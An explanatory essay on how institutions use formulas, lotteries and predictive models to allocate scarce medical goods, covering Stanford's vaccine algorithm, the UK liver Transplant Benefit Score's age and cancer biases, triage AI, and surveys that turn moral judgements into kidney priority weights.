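A reserve spares officials from deciding how many SOFA points a nurse's job is worth. They still have to decide how large the nurses' share should be, which is the same dispute but easier to bargain over. Reserves also suit vaccines better than ventilators. A state can split 100,000 doses in almost any proportion, but a hospital with one free ventilator can't divide it and would need a rule for assigning it to a category.

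### A lottery with extra tickets

In December 2021 the University of Pittsburgh's health system learned that it would get 450 doses of an antibody drug that protected people whose immune systems respond poorly to vaccines. Even after it limited eligibility to those at greatest risk, it had 10,834 candidates. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) describes how it chose among them.

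A committee of clinicians and community representatives rejected first come, first served and referrals by doctors because both would favour well-connected patients. It chose a lottery that gave two entries to each of the 1,800 people from the most disadvantaged neighbourhoods and one to everyone else. With 12,634 entries for 450 doses, people with one entry had a chance of about 3.6% and people with two had about 7.1%. In an unweighted lottery, everyone would have had a 4.2% chance.

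| | Plain lottery (simulated average) | Weighted lottery | Received the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 450 | 450 | 125 |
| From disadvantaged neighbourhoods | 75 | 131 | 36 |
| Black patients | 32 | 41 | 3 |

The extra entries raised the number of Black patients chosen, as the committee wanted, even though state guidelines did not permit it to consider race directly. Most of that benefit was lost after the draw, when 181 of the 450 people chosen declined the drug and 86 never answered the phone. Only three of the 41 Black patients chosen received it, about 7%, compared with 118 of 402 white patients, or 29%. The health system had arranged transport, local clinics and plainly worded phone calls, so the obstacle was probably more fundamental than logistics, and no change to the number of entries would have removed it.

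### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine used a formula to decide which of its staff should get the 5,000 doses in its first batch of COVID-19 vaccine. The formula selected seven of its about 1,300 residents, junior doctors who were treating COVID-19 patients every day. It prioritized some administrators and senior doctors who were working from home.

Ross and Brodwin (2020) explain in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* that Stanford's formula used hand-written rules, not machine learning. Staff earned points for age, with extra for those 65 and over or 25 and under, and for how common COVID-19 was in their job and department. Most residents were between those ages, so they got no age bonus. According to Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020), they also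 had no assigned "location" to enter because they rotate between departments.

Adding the points together was a mistake in itself, because a person's risk of dying from COVID-19 is roughly the chance of catching it multiplied by the chance of dying if infected. For a 68-year-old who sees patients only by video, the chance of catching it is close to zero, so age should hardly matter. In a sum, age still counts in full, however small the chance of infection.

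Stanford's leaders first blamed the algorithm. Residents protested, and that evening the hospital replaced the formula with a queue, which one doctor called "a free-for-all". A new committee then put clinical staff first, and within days Stanford had vaccinated more than 2,000 people. The residents could win because more doses were coming and they were doctors with reporters outside, advantages that a patient in respiratory failure does not have.

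Stanford had time to check its formula, because hospitals had known for months that a vaccine was coming. The University of California's hospital in San Francisco spent the autumn consulting doctors, administrators and ethicists. Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line* reports that the San Francisco hospital put everyone who worked in high-risk areas, including cleaners, into one priority group and chose at least some of the first appointments by lottery. Stanford could have caught its error in an afternoon. Andrew Beam, an epidemiologist at Harvard, suggested to Ross and Brodwin that it could have emailed staff the formula and asked them to enter their own details.

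### Machines at the scene

In a disaster zone there may be no time to consult anyone. DARPA, the American military's research agency, runs a programme called In the Moment to test whether people will delegate triage decisions to a system that shares their way of making them. Experienced medics disagree about hard cases, and the idea is that each would trust a system that decides as they do.

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents a test of the first step, whether a language model can take on a chosen style. Each triage scenario offers options that reflect a high or low level of some trait, such as risk aversion, fairness or a focus on protocol, and the model must pick the option that matches its target. In a demonstration from *ALIGN* (2025), one of the injured is a thief and another tried to stop the theft. When its target is high "moral desert", the model prioritizes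 the person who tried to stop the theft, citing their greater "moral merit".

The model hit its target, which is a problem because, under medical ethics, doctors should not rank patients by character. A medic may come to trust a system because it reproduces the medic's own prejudices, and the casualties chose neither the medic nor the system. Even if In the Moment finds that people readily delegate to systems that decide as they would, that will be evidence that medics are comfortable with the systems, not that the right patients get treated.

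Other projects try to measure casualties' conditions more accurately without changing the values used to set priorities. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) describes a system that its developers took to the field evaluations of another DARPA project, the Triage Challenge. The system uses a Bayesian network to combine several unreliable signs into one probability. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 casualties are in critical condition, and that a camera detects no movement in 90% of the critical casualties and 30% of the others. That is 180 critical casualties and 240 others, so a casualty who appears motionless has a 43% chance of being critical. Suppose also that a second sensor detects rapid breathing in 80% of critical casualties and 20% of the others, and that the two signs are unrelated within each group. Then 144 critical casualties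 and 48 others show both signs, and the chance that a casualty with both is critical rises to 75%. But medics who went only to people with both signs would miss 56 of the 200 critical casualties.

*ATRACT* (2026) proposes something similar for battlefields, where medics can be killed trying to reach the wounded. Software uses data from drones and wearable sensors to sort injuries into low, mild and severe. The system has an obvious gap, since civilians and enemy wounded would presumably not be wearing the sensors.

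Both projects intend a human to make the final decision. This safeguard is weaker when the medic can't see the casualty, because the medic would be checking the software's conclusion against the software's own data. Field exercises can show whether a system recognises injuries, but not whether it saves lives, because the casualties are simulated.

### When is speed a good enough reason?

At a crash site, deliberation delays treatment. If software can sort casualties more accurately than a medic in the same time, that is a strong reason to let it measure and sort them, even though it will sometimes be wrong. This argument from urgency is weaker for ventilators and barely applies to vaccines. Under New York's guideline, staff rescore ventilator patients every 48 hours, which leaves time for a doctor to notice that a patient is silent because of a lifelong disability, not a failing brain.

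A family cannot usefully argue about the rule in any of these settings once the patient is in the queue. A doctor might correct Omar's score on the spot, but nobody can settle that night whether his age should count. Anyone who wants to object to the rule has to do so before they know they will need the ventilator. Segal sees an advantage for algorithms here, because most patients never find out when a doctor has quietly rationed their care, whereas people can read and dispute a written rule. But they can do so only if somebody publishes it, and Stanford's residents did not know how the hospital was ranking them.

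Publishing the rule may not be enough either. New York's tiers were public for five years before the pandemic, but few readers could have guessed from the text that they would predict deaths only about as well as chance. Hospitals could test a proposed rule on last year's patients and publish who would have gone without treatment, by age, race and disability, and how many of them actually survived.

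## Does predicting outcomes lead to a fairer allocation?

A SOFA score helps doctors predict which patients will die. Britain's liver transplant scheme attempts the harder task of predicting how much each patient would gain from the particular liver on offer. Since March 2018 it has ranked adults nationwide using a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score. Before that, regional systems gave priority to the sickest patients using the UK End-stage Liver Disease score (UKELD), a simpler formula based on a few blood tests.

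NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, considered three goals, which the British Liver Trust, a charity, explains to patients. They are need (the sickest patient first), utility (whoever would probably live longest after the operation) and benefit (whoever would gain the most extra life). A working group recommended benefit in November 2014, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's current policy, *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025).

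### Two predictions and a subtraction

When a liver becomes available, a program predicts how long each eligible patient would survive without a transplant and how long they would survive with this liver. Each patient's score is the second figure minus the first. The patient with the highest score gets the offer, and if their surgeon declines it, the offer passes to the next patient.

The policy lists 22 characteristics that go into the score. Sixteen are about the patient, including age, blood test results and the size of any tumour, and six are about the donor, including age and diabetes. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, count 28 variables. The difference may come from the version of the formula or the method of counting. They call the system AI because its developers derived it from data and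 it is too complex for doctors or patients to calculate in their heads. The models are regressions, a much older technique than those behind chatbots, and one reader replied that calling them AI was "itself a kind of snake oil".

The score decides who receives the liver in only a little over a third of transplants. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* counts 6,623 transplants between March 2018 and September 2025, of which 2,389 went to patients ranked by the score. Patients whose livers have suddenly failed come first, along with some children and people who need several organs. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped go to a nearby hospital, where doctors choose the recipient.

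### Why five years matters

According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the service introduced the scheme to increase the years of life gained from donated livers. But both predictions cover only the next five years, because the developers had little data on longer periods. The British Liver Trust describes the score as a difference in the chance of being alive after five years. But Narayanan and colleagues refer to an expected survival of about 4.5 years with a transplant, which suggests that the formula adds up the time a patient is likely to live within the five years.

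Take two invented patients, Frank, who is 65, and Nadia, who is 30. Suppose that each faces a constant death rate h. The time a patient can expect to live within the next T years is then

(1 − e^(−hT)) / h

Suppose Frank's rate is 0.5 a year without a transplant and 0.06 with one, and Nadia's rates are 0.25 and 0.03. The table shows their expected years of life.

| Years counted | Frank without | Frank with | Frank's gain | Nadia without | Nadia with | Nadia's gain |
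|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.84 | 4.32 | 2.48 | 2.85 | 4.64 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 1.99 | 7.52 | 5.53 | 3.67 | 8.64 | 4.97 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 11.65 | 9.65 | 3.97 | 15.04 | 11.07 |
| No limit | 2.00 | 16.67 | 14.67 | 4.00 | 33.33 | 29.33 |

Nadia would gain twice as much life as Frank, but Frank scores higher on expected years of life gained over five years. He also leads on the increase in the chance of being alive after five years, by 66 percentage points to 57. Over ten years, Nadia would lead on that second measure, by 66 points to 54, but Frank would still lead on expected years of life. Whether a few more years of data would help Nadia therefore depends on which measure the formula uses.

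The limit also changes what the score measures. With a transplant, Frank and Nadia can expect almost the same number of years out of five, so most of the difference in their scores comes from how long they would live without one. Narayanan and colleagues report the same pattern in the real scheme. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so predicted survival with a new liver is similar for most groups, and the score mostly measures need. The service had adopted a more complicated formula to account for survival after transplant, but that part of the formula has very little effect on the score.

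The target variable was survival within five years, but the aim was years of life gained. Someone who checked only the inputs could easily miss this mismatch, because age is an ordinary medical fact to include. A patient group warned in 2015 that the five-year limit would understate the benefit to younger adults, and wrote that younger patients "have not yet had the chance to live their lives."

### How strong is the evidence of age bias?

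Frank comes first because he is likely to die sooner on the waiting list, and a sickest-first rule would choose him for the same reason. The five-year limit would not put him first on its own, since Nadia would score slightly higher if they had the same outlook without a transplant. Some of the advantage for older patients therefore reflects urgency, but the limit also leaves out the much longer future a younger patient could have, which might have outweighed that urgency.

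But urgency does not seem to explain everything. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations quote a 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues. It found that older patients, even those not ill enough to qualify for the waiting list, had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe disease. A sickest-first rule would not rank patients that way. The study shows how the formula treats different patients, but not how many young people died because of it.

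Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that it was "impossible" for anyone under 45 to score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 received livers because they had the highest score, and another 285 received livers by other routes. Trivedi's claim was therefore too strong, but these figures don't rule out bias. If the scheme allocated livers at its average rate, 133 is roughly one in seven of those allocated by score over the three years. Whether that is too few depends on how many people of that age were waiting and how ill they were.

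### The patients whose cancer counted as good news

The first version of the score also predicted longer survival without a transplant for patients with cancer than for otherwise identical patients without it. This made cancer patients' need appear smaller, and for about three years the scheme rarely gave them livers through the score.

The developers had built separate models for patients with and without cancer, using different sets of records. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in those records may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each model could look reasonable on its own, and the problem became obvious only when researchers ran the same patients through both.

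An older model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were at low risk. These patients had done well in the hospitals' records because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to send such patients home would have denied new patients the treatment that had kept earlier ones alive. Transplant records pose a similar danger because they show how patients fared under past decisions about who should receive a liver.

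NHS Blood and Transplant updated the formula in October 2022 to correct the cancer problem. In May 2023 it also removed the effect of being in hospital from the model for patients without cancer. In April 2025 the patient organisations were still asking whether the cancer correction had worked.

The reader who objected to the term AI also cited a reply by Raj and colleagues, who argued that young cancer patients often have more stable livers and that their cancer may return after an early transplant. So a low priority might be right for some of them, but having cancer would still not be a reason to expect someone to live longer.

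### Did fewer people die waiting?

Narayanan and colleagues say follow-up studies confirmed that the new scheme saves more lives than the old one. The service's own figures are more mixed. In the three years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill to stay on the list within a year of joining it. In the years since, the share has ranged from 6% to 12%. Within two years of joining, the share was 12% to 14% before the scheme and has been 9% to 14% since.

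The scheme did better than the old one in some years and no better in others. COVID-19 disrupted several of those years. The service also replaced regional lists with a national one when it introduced the score, which probably helped very ill patients in regions that had been short of livers. A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. A fairer test would run the old UKELD formula on the national list and compare the deaths.

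One-year survival after the operation did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring, since a scheme that reached sicker patients might have led to more deaths after surgery. But the main argument for predicting benefit was that better matching of livers to patients would lengthen lives, and this result is no evidence that it has.

### A return to need

A committee finished reviewing the scheme in 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to a draft of the committee's report, gives the main recommendations. PSC is a liver disease that doctors often diagnose in people in their twenties and thirties, so the charity's members had a strong interest in the result. The committee advised against using age as an unadjusted variable. It recommended a simpler score based on need that would include measures of quality of life and medical factors beyond UKELD, and give extra points for certain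 diagnoses. It also wanted patients to be able to calculate their own scores and to appeal.

Giving more weight to need is sensible because, as the British Liver Trust notes, doctors can predict who is likely to die without a transplant better than they can predict how long someone will live after one. But need alone would not favour the young. If the committee's rule put the sickest patient first, Frank would still rank above Nadia. To overtake him, she would need points for something else, such as years of potential life or the damage her illness was doing to her daily life.

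Quality of life is a good candidate, because some patients live for years with constant itching or exhaustion that barely affects their risk of death. Measuring it can also be dangerous. Giving more points to people whose liver disease makes life unbearable helps them, but giving less weight to years lived with a disability puts disabled people at a disadvantage. The committee acknowledged that nobody has a well-tested way to measure quality of life in liver patients.

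In December 2025 the service's medical director, Manas, announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the work would move to implementation under Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford (Manas, 2025). Rowe co-authored the age study with Attia, so a critic of the formula is now helping to replace it. Progress may still be slow, because PSC Support complained that changes the service's advisers had agreed were still not in place after more than five years.

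### When supply changes but the rule does not

Even a formula that everyone accepted could produce very different results for two groups depending on how scarce the good was. Suppose 100 people want a good, half from group A and half from group B. Officials give 20 of them high priority, 30 middle priority and 50 low priority.

| Priority | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15 | 5 | 20 |
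| Middle | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Low | 20 | 30 | 50 |

Under strict ranking, everyone in a higher category receives the good before anyone in a lower one. Let F be the number of people from a group in the categories that officials can serve in full. Let M be the number from that group in the next category, and let s be the share of that category that the remaining units can cover. If a lottery decides within the category, the expected share of a group of size N that receives the good is

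(F + sM) / N

With 35 units, for example, officials serve all 20 high-priority people and have 15 units left for the 30 in the middle, so s is one half. Group A's share is (15 + 7.5) / 50, or 45%.

| Units | Group A | Group B | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 5% | 10 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 30% | 10% | 20 | 3.0 |
| 35 | 45% | 25% | 20 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 60% | 40% | 20 | 1.5 |
| 75 | 80% | 70% | 10 | 1.1 |
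| 100 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1.0 |

As the supply rises from 20 to 50 units, the gap stays at 20 points while the ratio falls from 3 to 1.5, so an official could truthfully report either that inequality had halved or that it had not changed. Cutting the supply from 20 units to 10 halves the gap, but only because fewer people in each group receive anything. The gap and the ratio are not much use unless they are reported together, along with the number of units.

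This matters for the liver scheme because its supply is shrinking. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026) shows that the number of donors after brain death, whose livers the score allocates, fell from 785 in 2021/22 to 636 in 2025/26. If younger adults are concentrated lower in the ranking, they could lose a larger share of their chances of a transplant than older adults, even if the formula stayed the same.

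A more accurate model could narrow the gap or widen it. If the two groups had equal needs, each would have ten people in the high-priority category, and correcting the errors would remove the difference. But if the true numbers were 18 and 2, and the model had counted 15 and 5, a perfect model would widen the gap. With 20 units to allocate, the shares of the two groups receiving one would go from 30% and 10% to 36% and 4%. Whether that was fairer would depend on whether need was the right basis for the ranking, which can't be determined from the model's accuracy.

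Accuracy matters most when the good is neither extremely scarce nor plentiful. With 100 units for 100 people, nobody needs a ranking. With one unit for 100 people, even a crude model may find someone in great need, although a mistake would seriously harm the person who missed out.

### Better predictions or more places?

An agency with money to spend could improve its model or provide more of the good. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2024) compares how much welfare rises with a small improvement in prediction and with a small increase in access.

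In a hypothetical example, 20 out of 100 people are in serious trouble, and a job centre wants to reach them with intensive support.

| Places | Reached with the old model | Reached with a better model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 15 |
| 30 | 15 | 17 |
| 50 | 18 | 19 |
| 100 | 20 | 20 |

With 20 places, the better model reaches as many of the 20 worst-off people as the old one does with 30, so it is worth buying if it costs less than ten places. But the ten extra places would also help seven people outside that group, and the centre has to decide whether to include that benefit in the comparison.

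Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) used data on long-term unemployment in Germany to compare improving predictions with reaching more people, in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*. They found that where a model already predicts moderately well, reaching more people often does more good than a similar improvement in accuracy. The better choice still depends on what each option costs, because a software upgrade can serve a whole country, while each extra place in a program needs a caseworker's time every year.

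Sometimes an agency doesn't need individual predictions. *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) compares using them with targeting whole units, such as schools or neighbourhoods. In the paper's model, individual prediction does better only when the units are fairly similar and the budget is large.

A predictive model adds less when inequality between schools is high. Suppose four schools have 100 pupils each, and 70 of the 400 pupils are likely to drop out. The city can afford to tutor 100 pupils, or 90 if it also pays for a model. If 45% of the pupils the model selects would have dropped out, the model reaches 40.5 of them on average. If one school has 40 of the 70 pupils at risk, tutoring everyone there reaches almost as many. If the 70 are spread evenly, tutoring one school reaches only 17 or 18. Togo combined both methods, choosing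 the poorest districts first and then using phone data to find poor people within them.

The second approach does not suit livers, because patients are scattered and one organ cannot treat a neighbourhood. But the supply of livers can still grow. In July 2026 the health guidance body NICE recommended a procedure in which a machine pumps oxygenated blood through the liver for two hours while it is still in the donor's body, so that doctors can see how well the liver works before removing it. British Liver Trust's *Potential for hundreds more liver transplants* (2026) reports that 584 adults were on the active waiting list in March 2025, so hundreds of extra transplants would make a large difference.

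The procedure is mainly useful for donors whose hearts have stopped. In the scheme's first 90 months, surgeons carried out about 25 transplants for every 100 livers offered from these donors, compared with 80 per 100 from donors after brain death. Raising the rate from 25 to 40 would add about 130 transplants a year. When NICE recommended the procedure, eight of the ten retrieval centres could perform it but only about three used it regularly, according to NICE's *Novel life-saving liver procedure recommended, potentially enabling hundreds more transplants*.

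In the invented case, giving one liver to Nadia instead of Frank adds nearly 15 years of life. A second liver, for Frank, would add nearly 15 more, and both would get a transplant. The service can pursue both improvements, but only the first requires it to decide whose life should count for more.

### Should institutions predict at all?

*Against Predictive Optimization*, an earlier paper by the four people who analysed the liver scheme, argues more broadly that using predictions to make decisions about individuals has recurring flaws, and that institutions should often reject the practice. One flaw is that the outcome a model predicts may not match what the institution wants to achieve. Others are that many social outcomes are hard to predict, that the people a model is used on may differ from those in its training data, and that a good prediction doesn't always lead to a good decision.

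They object most clearly to courts jailing people before trial for crimes they have not committed, based on a model's prediction that may be little better than a coin toss. They acknowledge that liver allocation is different. Somebody must go without a liver whatever the service does, medical outcomes are often easier to predict than crimes, and there is little time to choose. They conclude that the liver scheme needs repair and do not argue for abolishing it.

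The alternative, UKELD, was also a formula. It was a statistical measure of how ill patients were, so giving up the newer score would mean using a simpler prediction. A simple formula is easier to check, which would have helped with the cancer problem, but it can be just as unfair if it measures the wrong thing.

Narayanan and colleagues also argue that automation pushes institutions towards utilitarianism, the view that the best decision is the one that produces the most total good. Years of life are easy to add up, but no committee wants to decide how many points a patient should lose for heavy drinking. They want the public to choose any utilitarian rules openly, though they do not object to such rules in themselves.

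The liver scheme shows that designers can resist that pressure. Some patients have conditions, called variant syndromes, that make life miserable without raising their risk of death much, so the score would rarely help them. The scheme therefore gives them a separate list, ordered by waiting time. A random draw gives each liver that reaches this stage a 10% chance of going to that list; otherwise, it goes to the main list. The service based these figures on the share of new patients who have such conditions.

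### The case for some randomness

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue for using chance more widely. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, they point out that a person with a weaker claim to a scarce good still has a claim, and that a strict ranking can give them no chance of receiving it. They also argue that predictions are too uncertain to justify letting every small difference in score decide who gets the good. If many institutions use similar models, strict rankings may exclude the same people everywhere. Their remedies include lotteries that give better odds to people with stronger claims.

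The liver scheme's precision supports the point about uncertainty, because no doctor could defend choosing between two people on the fifth decimal place of a survival estimate. The program calculates each score to five decimal places and, if two patients are still tied, ranks the one with the lower registration number first.

The more two patients' gains differ, the more years a lottery loses on average compared with always choosing the patient who would gain more. If one patient would gain 2.4 years and the other 2.2, a coin toss loses a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. If the second patient would gain only 0.8 years, a coin toss loses 0.8 of a year. A lottery with odds of three to one in favor of the first patient, in proportion to the two gains, loses 0.4.

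A supporter of maximising benefit can reply that uncertainty is no reason to randomise. If the best estimate is 2.4 for one patient and 2.2 for the other, choosing the first still does more good on average, however rough the estimates are. This seems right about average benefit, so the argument for a lottery has to rest mainly on the claim that each patient deserves a chance. Uncertainty matters because it reduces the expected loss of benefit from giving them that chance.

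That argument is stronger when patients are scored repeatedly. A patient who scores slightly too low for one liver will probably score slightly too low for the next, since most of the facts about them stay the same. Some patients at the top receive many offers because surgeons often turn down a liver that does not suit the patient. In the scheme's first 90 months, 69 patients had 11 or more offers and one had 34. A random draw among patients with similar scores would spread the offers more widely, but it could also delay a transplant for someone who was about to become too ill for surgery.

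Randomness helps much less when a score is biased. A lottery among the ten highest scorers would share chances fairly among them, but it would not help Nadia if the five-year limit had ranked her fiftieth.

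## Can people's moral judgements be turned into priority weights?

The committee that reviewed Britain's liver scheme wanted to give patients extra points for some diagnoses, so somebody has to decide how many. The number can look arbitrary if a few officials pick it. An alternative is moral preference elicitation, in which researchers ask people to judge particular cases, then fit a model to estimate how much each fact about a patient counted in their answers.

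Freedman and colleagues tried turning people's moral judgements into priority weights to break ties in kidney exchange. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and presented the result as a proof of concept that no hospital should adopt as it stood.

### From answers to weights

In the first survey, 100 people each named four facts about patients that ought to influence who gets a kidney and four that ought not to. Eighty said age should count and ten said it should not, though the instructions had used age as an example, which probably raised the first figure. Behaviour that affects health, such as diet or drug use, came second (53 to 5), and general health problems unrelated to the kidneys came third (44 to 9). Having dependants came fourth, with only 18 people saying it should count, and the researchers kept only the top three.

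That cut-off kept criminal record and contribution to society out of the model, although they too had more supporters than opponents, by nine to four and seven to three respectively. The researchers' choice of cut-off had therefore shaped the weights before anyone compared two patients.

In the second survey, each of the three features had two possible values, which made eight patient profiles and 28 pairs. A new group of 289 people judged every pair.

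| Age | Alcoholic drinks before diagnosis | Skin cancer in remission | Comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One a month | No | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | One a month | Yes | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Five a day | No | About 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | One a month | No | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Five a day | Yes | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | One a month | Yes | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Five a day | No | 23.6% | 0.011 |
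| 70 | Five a day | Yes | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest between two players. Each profile i has a score p_i, and the chance that a randomly chosen respondent prefers profile i to profile j is

p_i / (p_i + p_j)

A program finds the scores that best fit all 8,092 answers, with the top profile fixed at 1. (Pooling everyone's answers raises its own problems.) For the top two profiles, the formula gives 1 / 1.236, which predicts that about 81% of people would choose the patient without cancer. It also predicts that about 60% would choose a 30-year-old who drank heavily over a 70-year-old who rarely drank, if neither had cancer.

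These scores show how widely people agree, which is different from how much is at stake. Almost everyone prefers the top profile to the second, so its score is more than four times as high. An exchange that maximized the total score would choose one transplant for a patient with the top profile over four transplants for patients with the second, since 4 × 0.236 is less than 1. Respondents had not endorsed that choice, because the survey never asked them to compare one patient with several. Freedman and colleagues therefore used the scores only to choose among solutions with the largest possible number of transplants.

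### Who gained and who lost

The researchers tested the program by simulating five years of daily matching 20 times, with each planned match having a 50% chance of going ahead. About 62% of pairs found a match whether or not the program used the scores. Patients of every profile found matches at about the same rate without the scores, but when the program used them, patients with the top profile found matches nearly twice as often as patients with the bottom one.

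Almost all of this difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood group O or the donor has blood group AB. Other pairs kept roughly the same high chance of a match. The respondents judged patients on age, drinking and cancer, but blood group largely determined whether those judgements affected a particular patient.

When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, keeping the patients in the same order, the results were almost the same. This is probably because a tie often comes down to one patient against another, and then it only matters which one ranks higher.

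This makes the exact scores less of a concern but the order crucial, and the order can depend on the statistical model. Freedman and colleagues also fitted a simpler model, which scores each profile using separate weights for age, drinking and cancer. In its published scores, a 30-year-old heavy drinker without cancer ranks above a 30-year-old light drinker with cancer, the reverse of their order in the table. The raw answers support the table, since light drinkers won 66% of their comparisons and patients without cancer won 59%. The simpler model's scores may therefore contain an error, and an exchange that adopted them unchecked could have put patients in an order that the respondents did not choose.

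### Would people say the same next week?

A single survey is a good guide to people's values only if they would give much the same answers on another day. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, including six that were repeated in every session in a different layout. The researchers recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, but the results cover only the 19 and 52 who answered at least half of the questions.

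When one patient had a much stronger claim, people gave the same answer about 99% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues report that in controversial cases people departed from their usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time, although the results they list for individual cases range only from 10% to 14%. Someone who tossed a coin in each of 20 repeats would depart from their usual answer about 41% of the time, so the answers were far from random. Still, only five of the 52 people in the second study never changed an answer.

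Carelessness does not seem to explain this. In the second study, people took longer over answers that broke with their usual choice, in one case 13.7 seconds on average compared with 9.1. Answers changed most when the two patients scored nearly the same on the person's own estimated weights. This is a problem for the method, because close cases are the ones that reveal the weights. If one patient has the stronger claim in every respect, the answer doesn't show how many years of life should outweigh having a child to look after.

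The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, only slightly more than the 73% or so for models of two different people. Some of the disagreement is statistical noise, since even models of an invented, perfectly consistent respondent agreed only 89% of the time.

In a larger test, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (*Moral Change or Noise?*, 2025) analysed 404 of 1,410 participants, those who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. These people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. The researchers also trained models to predict each person's choices. With one type of model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable, and for the least stable group it tended to rise over time.

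Some participants relied on fewer facts in later sessions. They may have been tired and taken a short cut, in which case a designer should trust their earlier answers. Or they may have worked out what they cared about, in which case the designer should trust the later ones. The designer can't tell which happened from the choices alone.

### What simple weights leave out

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, studied how people reach these decisions by interviewing 20 Americans, who imagined helping a hospital committee write its rules. Half of them used thresholds or other rules that a fixed weight per unit cannot express. One participant saw no real difference between a patient with one child and a patient with two, because losing a parent would be terrible in either family. Suppose this person counts a first child as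 much as eight extra years of life and a second child for nothing. A model with a single weight per child might settle on about four years for each, which is wrong for both.

The importance of one fact could also depend on another. Some participants counted dependants only if they were young, and one gave more weight to waiting time when the patients were otherwise similar. In hard cases, some people added up points for each patient, while others went by a single fact. Four changed their minds while they were explaining themselves, and six were unsure of their judgements. A survey that records only the final choice misses all of this. (Interviews have their own weakness, since people's explanations may not match how they actually decided.)

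Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that allows for thresholds and facts that depend on each other. They tested it on the answers that Boerstler and colleagues had collected, and it predicted 90% of choices correctly in both studies. An ordinary weighted sum predicted 90% in one and 89% in the other, so the added realism barely improved the predictions.

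It did reveal more about how people decided. For one participant, extra years of life mattered only if the patient had no dependants. The weighted sum did not capture this at all, yet its accuracy for that person was only two percentage points lower, at 76%. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model has captured someone's reasons, and a model that hasn't could make serious errors about patients unlike those in the survey.

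### Asking the people who run transplants

The American transplant network used a related method to get advice on the weights for a real policy. It planned to rank patients for kidneys from deceased donors by a single score, an approach it calls continuous distribution. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, reports that 431 people compared eight considerations two at a time, rating each pair from 1 (equally important) to 9 (one is extremely important). Averaged across the participating groups, their ratings placed medical urgency first and closeness to the donor hospital last.

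About 65% of the participants worked at transplant hospitals, 10% were patients or their relatives, and 1% came from the general public or elsewhere. The report warned that this was "not a public opinion survey" and that the overall ratings leaned towards the views of hospital staff. It also included ratings that gave six groups equal weight. Alvin Roth had objected to the plan beforehand in *Deceased organ allocation in the U.S., moving towards a more continuous system* (2021), worrying about taking priority weights from "focus groups of interested parties".

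Some participants left comments objecting to the form of the rule, which they could not have done with ratings from 1 to 9. One opposed points for urgency because doctors could game them. Others wanted an exceptions process, outside the scoring system, for patients who can no longer have dialysis.

The network's federal overseer, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), later told it to pause related work on continuous distribution. According to HRSA's *A Year in Review*, the network first had to deal with organs going to patients out of sequence. The network has allocated lungs by continuous distribution since 2023, and HRSA reports that out-of-sequence allocations of lungs increased after the change. In these cases the organ goes to someone further down the list, so even carefully chosen weights do little for the patients ranked higher.

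### Is a preference a reason?

Respondents in Freedman and colleagues' second survey took seven minutes on average, or about 15 seconds per pair. Nobody had told them the outlook for a patient with skin cancer in remission. They also had nothing at stake, which is partly an advantage, because people who don't know whether they will ever need a kidney have less reason to bias the rule than patients and surgeons, who may favour weights that help themselves or their hospitals.

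Popular prejudice is harder to deal with. The Bradley-Terry scores imply that about 91% of respondents would choose a 30-year-old who rarely drank over an otherwise identical heavy drinker. The interviews suggest two possible motives for such answers. Some people feared that a heavy drinker would not look after the new kidney, which is a prediction that doctors can check. Others thought that patients who had ignored warnings deserved less. A hospital might accept the prediction but refuse to punish patients for their past, and the survey produces only a single weight that combines both motives.

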